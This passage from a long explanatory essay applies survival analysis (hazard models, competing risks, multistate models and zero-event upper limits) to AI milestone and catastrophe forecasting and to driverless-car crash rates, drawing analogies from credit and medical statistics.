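| Average the survival probabilities (correct) | 13.9% | 56.6% | 72.6% |
| Average the two hazards, giving 16% | 14.8% | 79.8% | 99.2% |
| Use the hazard at average computing power, giving 7.7% | 7.5% | 53.9% | 90.2% |

Averaging the hazards overstates the chance of the milestone because it keeps half the weight on the fast path forever, even as years without the milestone make the slow path more likely. Averaging computing power first introduces an error in the other direction, because the hazard rises exponentially with the covariate, so the hazard at the average covariate is lower than the average hazard. The table assumes that the covariate is the logarithm of computing power, which makes 7.7% the geometric mean of the two hazards. Duffie and colleagues point out that these two errors do not cancel,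 although in the table they nearly do at ten years by coincidence.

### By 2030 or less likely every year?

A common argument is that a milestone such as AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or become less likely each year after that. Computing power has grown quickly because investment has, and investment cannot keep multiplying for long because money, chips and electricity are limited. Once growth slows, each year adds less to what AI developers can try.

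A small model shows what this argument requires. Its covariate is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. If algorithms therefore contribute at least as much as computing power, effective compute doubles at least four times a year. Suppose it doubles exactly four times a year through 2030 and once a year after that.

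There are two simple ways to connect the hazard to effective compute:

- **Level model.** The hazard depends on how much effective compute developers have. It is 3% in 2027, close to the rate implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and each doubling multiplies it by 1.1.
- **Pace model.** Each doubling has the same chance of bringing the milestone, so the yearly hazard depends on how many doublings happen that year. The hazard is 1.45% per doubling, which gives the same total chance by the end of 2030 as the level model.

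| | Level model | Pace model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in 2027 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Hazard in 2030 | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| Hazard in 2031 | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| Hazard in 2035 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Chance in 2031–2035 if it has not happened by then | 56.9% | 7.0% |

Only the pace model supports the argument. Under the level model, slower growth makes the hazard rise more slowly but does not lower it, because developers keep the computing power they have. The slowdown still reduces the chance in 2031–2035 to 57%, compared with 82% if effective compute had kept doubling four times a year.

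The pace model makes sense if the milestone follows almost automatically once effective compute crosses an unknown threshold, because another year at the same level then adds almost no chance of reaching the milestone. The level model makes sense if the milestone also requires ideas and experiments that could succeed at any time once developers have enough computing power.

Both probably play a part, as they do in Gan's hazard for an AI catastrophe. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster who gives the two models equal weight should put the chance that it arrives in 2031–2035 at 32%. That delay would not favor either model, since both gave the milestone the same chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

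If a forecaster's probability distribution peaks around 2030, that is not evidence that the forecaster expects the hazard to fall afterwards. In the level model, the hazard rises every year, yet the probability as of today that the milestone arrives in a given year falls from 10.2% for 2031 to 9.7% for 2032 and 7.6% for 2035. It falls because the milestone is increasingly likely to have happened already.

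The slowdown is also uncertain. Limits on investment directly affect computing power, but going from four doublings a year to one also requires slower algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress still contributed two doublings a year after growth in computing power stopped, the pace model's hazard would halve instead of falling by three quarters. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage would probably slow algorithmic progress as well.

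Progress could also speed up. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's doubled pace of progress probably already meets the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, in which case investment after 2030 would hardly matter.

### Choosing a coefficient without any events

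The 1.1 in the level model is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. With the same 3% hazard in 2027 and the same slowdown, the chance of the milestone by the end of 2035 is 24% if effective compute has no effect on the hazard, 66% if each doubling multiplies the hazard by 1.1, and 99% if each doubling multiplies it by 1.2. By comparison, Duffie and colleagues estimated the coefficient for distance to default from 497 defaults, with a standard error of only about 3%.

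A forecaster cannot estimate the coefficient from the record of a milestone that has never happened. The likelihood of a record with no events is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so a lower hazard always gives a higher likelihood. The record can be evidence against coefficients that would have made the milestone likely by now, but it can never be evidence for a positive coefficient over zero. The forecaster has to set the coefficient by judgment or use an estimate from other events.

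The parameters in Gan's model are based on judgment. Gan chose some directly and fitted others to a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, unrestrained development takes 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan describes the results as illustrative and also reports a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe. Fitting parameters to a scenario makes the model consistent with the scenario's assumptions, but it adds no evidence that they are true.

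Borrowing requires a set of past milestones whose hazards responded to computing power in the same way, and it can mislead. For example, a forecaster who fitted the level model to famous open problems in mathematics through 2025 would probably have found that computing power had little effect, just before the rate of solutions rose about seventyfold. A smooth exponential formula misses an effect that appears only above some level of capability.

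Even with events to study, it would be hard to separate the effects of computing power, investment and capability, because all three have risen together. Credit models have this problem with less closely related covariates. Duffie and colleagues found that a higher S&P 500 return over the past year goes with a higher default hazard, after accounting for the other covariates. They suggest that this may be because the index moves together with firms' own stock returns. A forecaster who read the coefficient as a causal effect would conclude that a rising stock market causes companies to default. For AI, investment acts largely by paying for computing power and researchers, so a forecaster who sets a separate coefficient for investment by judgment can easily count the same effect twice.

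The covariates are also hard to measure. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. (Another commenter, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" means the largest models could have used more.) A forecaster relying on those public estimates would have attributed gains from better algorithms to computing power.

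One alternative is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. It reflects both computing power and algorithms, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published how their models' loss has fallen over time. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

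AI's contribution to research is even harder to measure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

These problems are strong reasons not to take the model's probabilities at face value. Because the formula is exponential, a small difference in a guessed coefficient changes the probability from 24% to 99%, and the calculation can make the result look better founded than the guess it depends on.

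Including covariates can still be justified because leaving them out is also a judgment. A constant hazard sets the coefficient on computing power to zero, which few people who expect computing power to matter would choose. With covariates, two forecasters can see whether they disagree about how fast computing power will grow or about how much it matters, and they can check the growth forecast every year. The model is better suited to comparing scenarios under a stated range of coefficients than to producing a single probability.

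### One breakthrough, many milestones

Duffie and colleagues assumed that firms' defaults are independent of one another once the paths of the covariates are known. Defaults would then be correlated only because measured conditions, such as interest rates, affect all the firms. But their model implies less correlation between defaults than other researchers have observed, and they report that later tests rejected the assumption.

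Two natural explanations are that one firm's failure can directly harm others, such as its suppliers, and that the firms may share a risk that no covariate measures. This shared risk is frailty again, but common to a whole group instead of specific to each case.

AI milestones are connected in the same two ways. A system that automates AI research would directly raise the hazard of later milestones. A new training method could bring many milestones forward at once, including some that seem unrelated, and data on computing power would not predict it. The 2026 jump in solved mathematics problems looks like such a shock.

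Suppose a forecaster is following ten milestones, each with a 10% chance of happening this year. If they are independent, the chance that at least five happen is 0.16%. Now suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening, and each milestone has a 55% chance with the breakthrough and a 5% chance without it. Each milestone's overall chance is still 10%, so the expected number is still one. But the chance of at least five is now 7.4%, about 45 times as high, and the chance of none rises from 35% to 54%.

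Anyone preparing for several milestones at once should therefore plan for long quiet periods and sudden clusters, even if each forecast is accurate. Five milestones reached within a few months may reflect a single breakthrough, so they are much weaker evidence about the long-run rate than five independent events would be.

### When each advance speeds up the next

Defaults in a credit model have little effect on the interest rate, but advances in AI research may change the covariate itself, because more capable AI can speed up the search for further advances. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) is a mathematical study of how random the timing of such a feedback loop would be.

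In this model, AI capability A grows in separate steps, called ideas, each of which multiplies capability by 1 + h. Between ideas, the hazard of the next one arriving is constant and proportional to A^ε, so it jumps each time an idea arrives. The exponent ε is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With estimates of 1.40 and 1.01 from an earlier working paper on automated AI research, ε is 0.39.

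If ε is positive, each expected wait is shorter than the last by a constant factor. When each idea doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the next takes 76% as long (a factor of 2^(−0.39)). The expected waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and the infinite series sums to 19.0 months. In the equations, capability becomes infinite at that point, which the paper calls an explosion. If ε is zero or negative, the waits never shrink and no explosion happens.

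If ideas were infinitely small and progress perfectly smooth, Li and colleagues calculate that the explosion would come after 16.65 months.

 

| Size of each idea | Mean time to explosion | 5%–95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | Almost zero |
| 10% improvement | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14.0% |
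| Tenfold improvement | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 19.6% |

All four rows start from the same average growth rate. The spread is wider when growth comes from a few large ideas, because there are fewer waits to average out. With 1% improvements, the total wait is the sum of hundreds of short waits, and the unusually long and short ones largely cancel. With tenfold improvements, the wait for the first idea makes up 59% of the expected total, so the date depends largely on when that idea arrives. If each expected wait is q times the previous one, the standard deviation of the total wait divided by its mean is √((1 − q)/(1 + q)). This ratio is 4% for 1% improvements and 65% for tenfold ones.

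The relative uncertainty about the remaining time also stays the same as the explosion approaches, because after each idea the remaining time has the same distribution on a shorter scale. For ideas that double capability, Li and colleagues calculate that a twelve-month response must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their illustration starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance.

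Uncertainty about ε contributes more to the chance of a late date than luck with individual ideas does. Using a published range for the returns to research, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that an explosion happens. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months in the smooth version, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The mean wait is infinite, because values of ε just above zero give extremely long waits.

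Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts. Nobody can measure the size of an idea, and the model puts no limits on computing power or data and assumes that AI developers can use each idea immediately. If the model includes a fixed delay before new ideas are deployed, however short, capability never becomes infinite, although it can still grow extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

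## Outcomes that can pre-empt one another

The models so far assume that a wait can end only when the milestone arrives. But a permanent halt to AI research, a major war or a catastrophe could come first and rule the milestone out. Statisticians call outcomes competing events when whichever happens first prevents the others. For example, a borrower who repays a loan early can no longer default on it.

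### Two ways for a loan to end

Credit models such as the one in *A Bayesian approach to modeling mortgage default and prepayment* (2017) give each loan two hazards, one for default and one for early repayment. Suppose these are 1% and 10% a year for a group of 1,000 loans. Within ten years, borrowers will repay about three fifths of the loans early and default on 6.1%, or 61 loans. A lender who looks only at the default hazard would expect 95 defaults (1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%), which is too high because loans repaid early can no longer default.

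The lender is wrong to treat repaid loans as censored, because a repaid loan can no longer default. Censoring gives a loan the same future hazard as the loans still under observation, which makes sense when its record merely stops and it could still default later. According to *The C-index illusion* (2026), treating early repayment as censoring always biases the estimated risk of default upward, and credit researchers have worried about this for years.

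The default hazard, defaults divided by loan-years observed, is still correct. The lender makes the error when converting that hazard into a probability of default as if loans could not be repaid early.

### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

The cause-specific hazard h_k(t) is the chance per unit of time that event k happens in the next short interval, given that none of the competing events has happened yet. Write H_k(t) for the same hazard added up from time 0 to time t. Two formulas turn these hazards into probabilities:

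- S(t) = e^(−(H₁(t) + H₂(t) + …)), the probability that nothing has happened by time t
- I_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(s) S(s) ds, the cumulative incidence of event k

The cumulative incidence of event k is the probability that k has happened by time t, before any competing event. For k to happen first at time s, none of the events can have happened earlier, which has probability S(s), and k must then happen in the next instant. The integral adds up these probabilities over all times s from 0 to t.

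If the hazards are constant and sum to h, the formula becomes I_k(t) = (h_k / h)(1 − e^(−ht)). The first factor is the share of first events that are of type k, and the second is the chance that any event has happened by time t.

In a hypothetical AI forecast, the annual hazard is 6% for the milestone, 3% for a permanent halt, and 1% for a disruption, such as a war or catastrophe, that permanently disables AI development.

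| Outcome within 20 years | Cumulative incidence | Treating the rivals as censoring |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 51.9% | 69.9% |
| Permanent halt | 25.9% | 45.1% |
| Disabling disruption | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| None of these | 13.5% | |

The three probabilities in the right-hand column add up to 133%, but only one of the events can come first, so they can't all be forecasts for the same world.

The 52% is the chance that the milestone actually arrives within 20 years. The 70% is the chance that it would arrive in that time if nothing could stop it and its own hazard stayed at 6%. The two probabilities are close after five years (24% and 26%) but far apart after fifty (60% and 95%). Cumulative incidence can never exceed 60% here, because 40% of first events are halts or disruptions. The never-fraction is therefore 40%, even though nobody has assumed that the milestone is technically impossible.

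### Estimating cumulative incidence from records

The Aalen-Johansen estimator calculates cumulative incidence without assuming a shape for the hazards. At each event time, we take the share of cases under observation that have event k and multiply it by the probability that no event of any type had happened before. The running total of these products is the cumulative incidence of event k. The table applies the method to six hypothetical loans.

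| Year | Loans under observation | Event | Default so far | Early repayment so far | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Repaid early | 0% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 5 | Default | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 4 | Repaid early | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 3 | Still running, record ends | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 2 | Default | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 1 | Still running, record ends | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

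In year 5, for example, one of the two remaining loans defaults. The chance of a loan reaching that year without default or repayment is 50%, so the default column rises by 25 percentage points. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that counts the repaid loans as censored would give a 60% chance of default by then.

Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, show how large the error can be in real data. They followed 329 men with HIV until either AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus appeared. Treating each event as censoring for the other gave probabilities of 56.7% and 49.6% after 13 years, which again add up to more than 100%. The Aalen-Johansen estimates were 40.8% and 37.5%.

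The same method would suit a large set of AI benchmark tasks where AI systems solve some tasks and maintainers withdraw others. For a single milestone that hasn't happened yet, the forecaster has to supply the hazards.

### Why a lower hazard can mean a higher probability

Each outcome's cumulative incidence depends on every hazard, so changing one hazard changes the probabilities of all the outcomes. If research in the invented AI forecast slows and the milestone's hazard halves to 3%, the chance that a disabling disruption comes first within 20 years rises from 8.6% to 10.8%. The hazard of disruption hasn't changed, but the milestone is now less likely to happen before a disruption does.

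An event can become more likely when its own hazard falls. Putter and colleagues imagine two groups of 10,000 people with HIV. In one group, 30% of those still at risk develop AIDS in each round and 30% develop the dangerous virus. The other group has a protective mutation that lowers these rates to 10% for AIDS and 27% for the dangerous virus. After two rounds, the dangerous virus has come first for 4,200 people without the mutation and 4,401 with it. The mutation prevents so many cases of AIDS that more people remain at risk of developing the dangerous virus.

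Jason Fine and Robert Gray proposed a regression method in 1999 that relates covariates directly to cumulative incidence. It uses a different rate, called the subdistribution hazard:

−d ln(1 − I_k(t)) / dt = h_k(t) S(t) / (1 − I_k(t))

The denominator includes cases that have already ended in a rival event, even though they can no longer have event k. In the AI example, this rate falls from 6% a year at the start to 1.7% after twenty years. It is the hazard someone would assign if they knew the milestone hadn't arrived but didn't know whether a halt or disruption had already ruled it out.

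A positive Fine-Gray coefficient shows that a covariate raises the probability of the event, but doesn't show how. A treaty that prevented halts would have a positive coefficient for the milestone even if it did nothing to speed up research. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, therefore recommend cause-specific hazards for studying causes and cumulative incidence for prognosis and decisions. A forecaster asking whether more computing power brings an AI milestone closer needs the milestone's cause-specific hazard, while someone deciding how to prepare needs its cumulative incidence.

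### Forecasts "conditional on no catastrophe"

Forecasters often assume that no catastrophe, war or other rival event will intervene, as the AI Futures Project does with deliberate slowdowns. This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question, but people can easily leave out the assumption when they repeat the number. A reader who sees "70% within 20 years" will naturally take 70% as the chance that the milestone will happen, but in the example that chance is 52%.

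Medical researchers often make the equivalent mistake. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals and found that 24 used Kaplan-Meier estimates that treated competing events as censoring.

The phrase itself is also ambiguous. Someone who gives a forecast "conditional on no catastrophe" in the example could mean any of these:

- **No disruptions, but halts can still happen.** The chance of the milestone within 20 years is 56%.
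- **Neither disruptions nor halts can happen.** The chance is 70%.
- **Neither happened first.** Of the histories in which no halt or disruption comes first within the 20 years, 79% include the milestone. This is the highest figure because an early milestone leaves less time for a rival to come first.

The condition that nobody halts development matters more over longer horizons. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance within two years under that condition, and a reader thinks a permanent halt has a hazard of 5% a year. If both hazards are constant, the reader should lower the 50% only to 48%. If the forecast were 50% within 25 years, the reader should lower it to 31%.

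To make this adjustment, a forecaster converts the conditional forecast back into a hazard and then adds the rival hazards. Multiplying the forecast by the chance of no rival event over the whole period gives too low an answer, because it leaves out cases in which the milestone arrives and a halt or disruption follows. In the 20-year example, this multiplication gives 70% × 45%, or 31%.

### What data on first events cannot show

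The 52% is correct for the stated hazards whether or not the causes are related. The 70% also depends on the assumption that the milestone would have been just as likely to occur soon in histories where a halt or disruption came first as in histories where nothing had happened yet.

No amount of data on first events can test the assumption that the causes are independent. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) supposes that each case has a potential waiting time for every cause, meaning how long it would wait if that were the only cause. We see only the shortest of these times. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of first events, there is a model with independent waiting times that reproduces it exactly, so a perfect fit by such a model is not evidence that the causes are independent. The model gives each waiting time the observed cause-specific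 hazard for its cause and makes it independent of the others.

In an example from the paper, the probability that the two waiting times exceed t₁ and t₂ respectively is e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂). If the first cause were the only one, the chance of lasting ten years would be e^(−1), or 36.8%. The last term in the exponent makes long waits for one cause tend to go with short waits for the other, and it raises the observed hazard of the first cause from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.02t. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate the ten-year chance as 13.5%, and could not detect the error from the data.

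The data do set limits, and Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Peterson with the tightest bounds at any one time. In the AI example, the chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years if no halt or disruption could come first is between 52% and 86%. The lower bound assumes that none of the histories that ended in a halt or disruption would otherwise have reached the milestone in that time, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have.

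*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which covariates make the potential waiting times identifiable in common regression models. This requires many cases with different covariate values, but AI development has only one history.

Racing between AI developers is a likely reason for the causes to be related, because it could raise the hazards of both the milestone and a catastrophe. Suppose racing and restraint are equally likely. Under racing, the annual hazard is 10% for the milestone and 4% for catastrophe. Under restraint, it is 2% for the milestone and zero for catastrophe.

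| Chance of the milestone within 20 years | |
|---|---|
| With catastrophes possible | 50% |
| Treating catastrophes as censoring | 55% |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophes, racing still equally likely | 60% |
| Ending the race prevents catastrophes | 33% |

The censoring calculation gives 55%, which matches neither way of preventing catastrophe. This figure is wrong because catastrophes happen only under racing, where the milestone was also closer. Koller and colleagues cite a medical parallel. How long people would live if nobody died of lung cancer depends on whether better chemotherapy or quitting smoking prevented those deaths, since quitting would also prevent many deaths from heart disease.

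Gorfine and Nevo (2026) argue in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* that imagining a world without competing events is often impossible or uninformative, although imagining one without censoring usually makes sense. For AI, imagining a world without a catastrophe is useful if the forecaster specifies what would prevent it, which thephrase "conditional on no catastrophe" leaves out.

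### Risk per unit of capability and risk per unit of time

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race directly. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and during that period a catastrophe can happen first. Its hazard, which has the same two parts as in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, is

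λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, speed is how fast F is rising, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having AI this capable in use. The term k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of new capability, whose properties nobody knows yet.

If safety knowledge never grows, halving the speed of development leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because developers still take every step, but doubles the total state hazard, because AI spends twice as long at each level. A pause would also only postpone the step hazard, while the state hazard keeps accumulating. Slowing down therefore makes development safer in this model only if people learn something useful about safety in the extra time.

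At full speed, the period takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, with the two kinds of hazard contributing equally. If developers instead pause for 12 months at the start and continue safety research, the probability falls to 40% and the cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51. Only 0.02 of the remaining 0.51 comes from state hazard during the pause. The rest comes afterward, when the extra safety knowledge has made every step less dangerous.

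The effect of the pause depends heavily on when it starts, because the state hazard rises steeply with capability. Gan's formulas give a probability of about 67% if the same pause starts halfway up the capability scale and 77% if it starts at 0.6, which is slightly worse than no pause. By then much of the step hazard has passed, and the pause keeps a far more dangerous AI in use for another year.

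In this model, racing shortens the period but makes a catastrophe more likely. Three competing companies finish the period in 18 months, with a 25% chance of getting through it without a catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and raise that chance to 94%. Compared with companies under the limit, the racing companies are more likely to have reached the milestone after two years but much less likely after six. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where the hazard of disruption didn't depend on the pace of research, so slower research gave a disruption more time to come first.

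Gan imposed these totals rather than estimating them from data. The 40%, the 18 months and the 75% are all judgments by the AI Futures Project. It gave the 40% for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and chose the rate of safety learning to match. The equal split between state and step hazard is also an assumption.

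The results are sensitive to these choices. If safety research produces knowledge at three quarters of the assumed rate, the chance of catastrophe after the pause is 60%, and at twice the assumed rate it is 6%. The model is good evidence that the effect of a pause depends on which kind of hazard dominates and on how fast people learn, but it is no evidence that a pause would cut the risk to 40%.

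### Pauses that end

A milestone can still arrive after governments lift a pause, so a temporary pause is not a competing event. The forecast probability of reaching the milestone by a given date will be too low if the model treats the pause as permanent, and too high if it ignores the pause. If the dates of the pause are known, the forecaster can lower the milestone's hazard for that period. If they aren't, a multi-state model can include the pause as a state that AI development may enter and leave.

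*An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model with the right structure. In the reversible illness-death model, a healthy person can fall ill or die, and a sick person can recover or die. For AI, ordinary development replaces health, a pause replaces illness, and two permanent endings, the milestone and a disabling disruption, replace death.

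Keep the hazards of the invented forecast, but suppose that halts are now temporary and governments lift them at a rate of 20% a year, so the average pause lasts five years. The milestone can't arrive during a pause, but a disruption can. Let D be the probability that development is under way and P the probability that a pause is in force. They change at these rates:

- D′ = −0.10D + 0.20P
- P′ = 0.03D − 0.21P

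In the first equation, 0.10 is the combined hazard of the milestone, a pause and a disruption, and 0.20P is the flow from a pause back into development. The probability of reaching the milestone by time t is 0.06 times the integral of D up to t.

| | Permanent halts | Temporary pauses | No halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone within 20 years | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| Milestone eventually | 60% | 84% | 86% |
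| Halt or pause in force at year 20 | 26% | 5% | 0% |

Temporary pauses barely reduce the chance that the milestone eventually arrives. They reduce it only because a disruption has more time to come first.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator can also give these probabilities when we have records of many cases. At each event time, we divide the number of moves between each pair of states by the number of cases in the starting state, put the results in a matrix, and multiply the matrices in order. A lender could use this method to follow borrowers who miss payments and then catch up. The rates for AI pauses in the example are guesses.

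A constant lifting rate is also a strong assumption. Governments might set a fixed term, or a pause might become harder to lift the longer it lasts. A semi-Markov model can handle both cases because it lets the hazard depend on how long development has been in its current state, in this case the pause. Development may also differ after a pause. In Gan's model, companies' computing power keeps growing during a pause, so capability research can move faster once it resumes. A forecaster who expects this should add a separate state for resumed development, with a higher milestone hazard.

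Questions about pauses also need more careful wording than questions about permanent events. Gorfine and Nevo point out that an effect in a reversible process could be on the first entry into a state, the total time spent there or how often it recurs. In the example, there is a 26% chance that at least one pause begins within 20 years, but only a 5% chance that one is in force at the end of that period.

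## Estimating an incident rate when exposure is known

Because incidents recur, we can estimate an AI system's incident rate directly from how many incidents it has caused and how much people have used it. Driverless taxis have unusually good records of both. US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage.

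### From counts to a rate

With a good exposure unit, doubling the exposure roughly doubles the expected number of incidents. For cars, the unit is usually miles. For an AI agent, it could be tasks, actions or hours of running time. A day-long task gives an agent far more chances to delete the wrong file than a one-minute task does, so a rate per task makes an agent look worse if people give it longer tasks.

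Two incident rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of an incident. Waymo must report any contact that damages property, however slightly, while most data on human drivers come from police reports. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this.

The units must match too. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles driven, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company that divides its own crashes by its own miles gets a rate of crashed vehicles. If that rate is compared with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver will look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

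The estimated rate is the number of incidents, k, divided by the exposure, E. The lower end of the standard 95% interval is the rate at which k or more incidents would have had a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have had a 2.5% chance. When k is large, (k ± 1.96√k) / E approximates this interval well.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives rates per million miles. The crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

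| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 | 0.002–0.032 | 0.21 |

The upper end of the interval for serious injuries is 14 times the lower end, but it is still only about 15% of the human rate. When the difference is this large, even a rough estimate can show which rate is lower. However, the count of three may be too low because Waymo leaves out crashes for which it doesn't yet have a police report.

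### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The methods behind these figures come from peer-reviewed studies. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo had significantly lower rates for all three outcomes in the table, and none of 11 crash types was significantly more common. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%).

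Other crash types have fallen much less. Waymo's latest data include 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half the 169 expected from human drivers over the same distance. But rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares shares like these. That method needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether a crash type has become more or less frequent.

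Most of this research comes from Waymo itself, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which auto insurers fund, read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles met that standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, the uncertainty from counting only 64 crashes puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%.

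The institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But its results for police-reportable crashes varied widely by city. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, so both could be right, but neither alone shows how much safer the cars are there.

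### When there have been no incidents

A system with no incidents has an estimated rate of zero, which is rarely believable. An upper limit is more useful. Setting the Poisson chance of no incidents, e^(−λE), to 5% and solving for the rate λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / E = 2.996 / E, or about 3 / E.

If an agent has run 1 million tasks without an incident, the 95% upper limit on its incident rate is 3 per million tasks. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no incidents in that many tasks would be less than 5%.

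In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND's answer was 275 million miles without a death. The formula gives the same answer, since 2.996 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 274.9 million.

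A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and one five times as safe would have a 55% chance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, because the test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough.

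Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles, though they carried paying passengers and the company had already judged them safe by other means. Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for human drivers, that mileage would result in about three deaths on average.

The zero-event limit is also a useful check on reported percentage reductions. Waymo's site lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash give an upper limit of 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a limit of 0.35, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta record is consistent with no improvement.

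Banks have the same problem with very safe borrowers, such as governments, which may go years without a default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed using the upper limit as the estimate. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes this method as widely used.

In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in its safest grade, 400 in the middle grade and 300 in the riskiest, and none of them defaults in a year. Taken alone, the safest grade would have an upper 95% limit of 2.95% on its default probability, because it has so few borrowers. But if the grades are in the right order, its default probability can't be higher than the average for all 800, which gives a limit of 0.37%. This reasoning doesn't apply to the riskiest grade, so its limit is based only on its own 300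 borrowers and is 0.99%.

An AI developer could use the same argument by pooling a new model's clean record with that of an older model. This is valid only if the new model is at least as safe as the old one, which is often what the developer wants to show. The limit also depends on the confidence level. For the safest grade, it is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche thought levels below 95% were more suitable for estimating default probabilities.

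### Borrowing experience from similar systems

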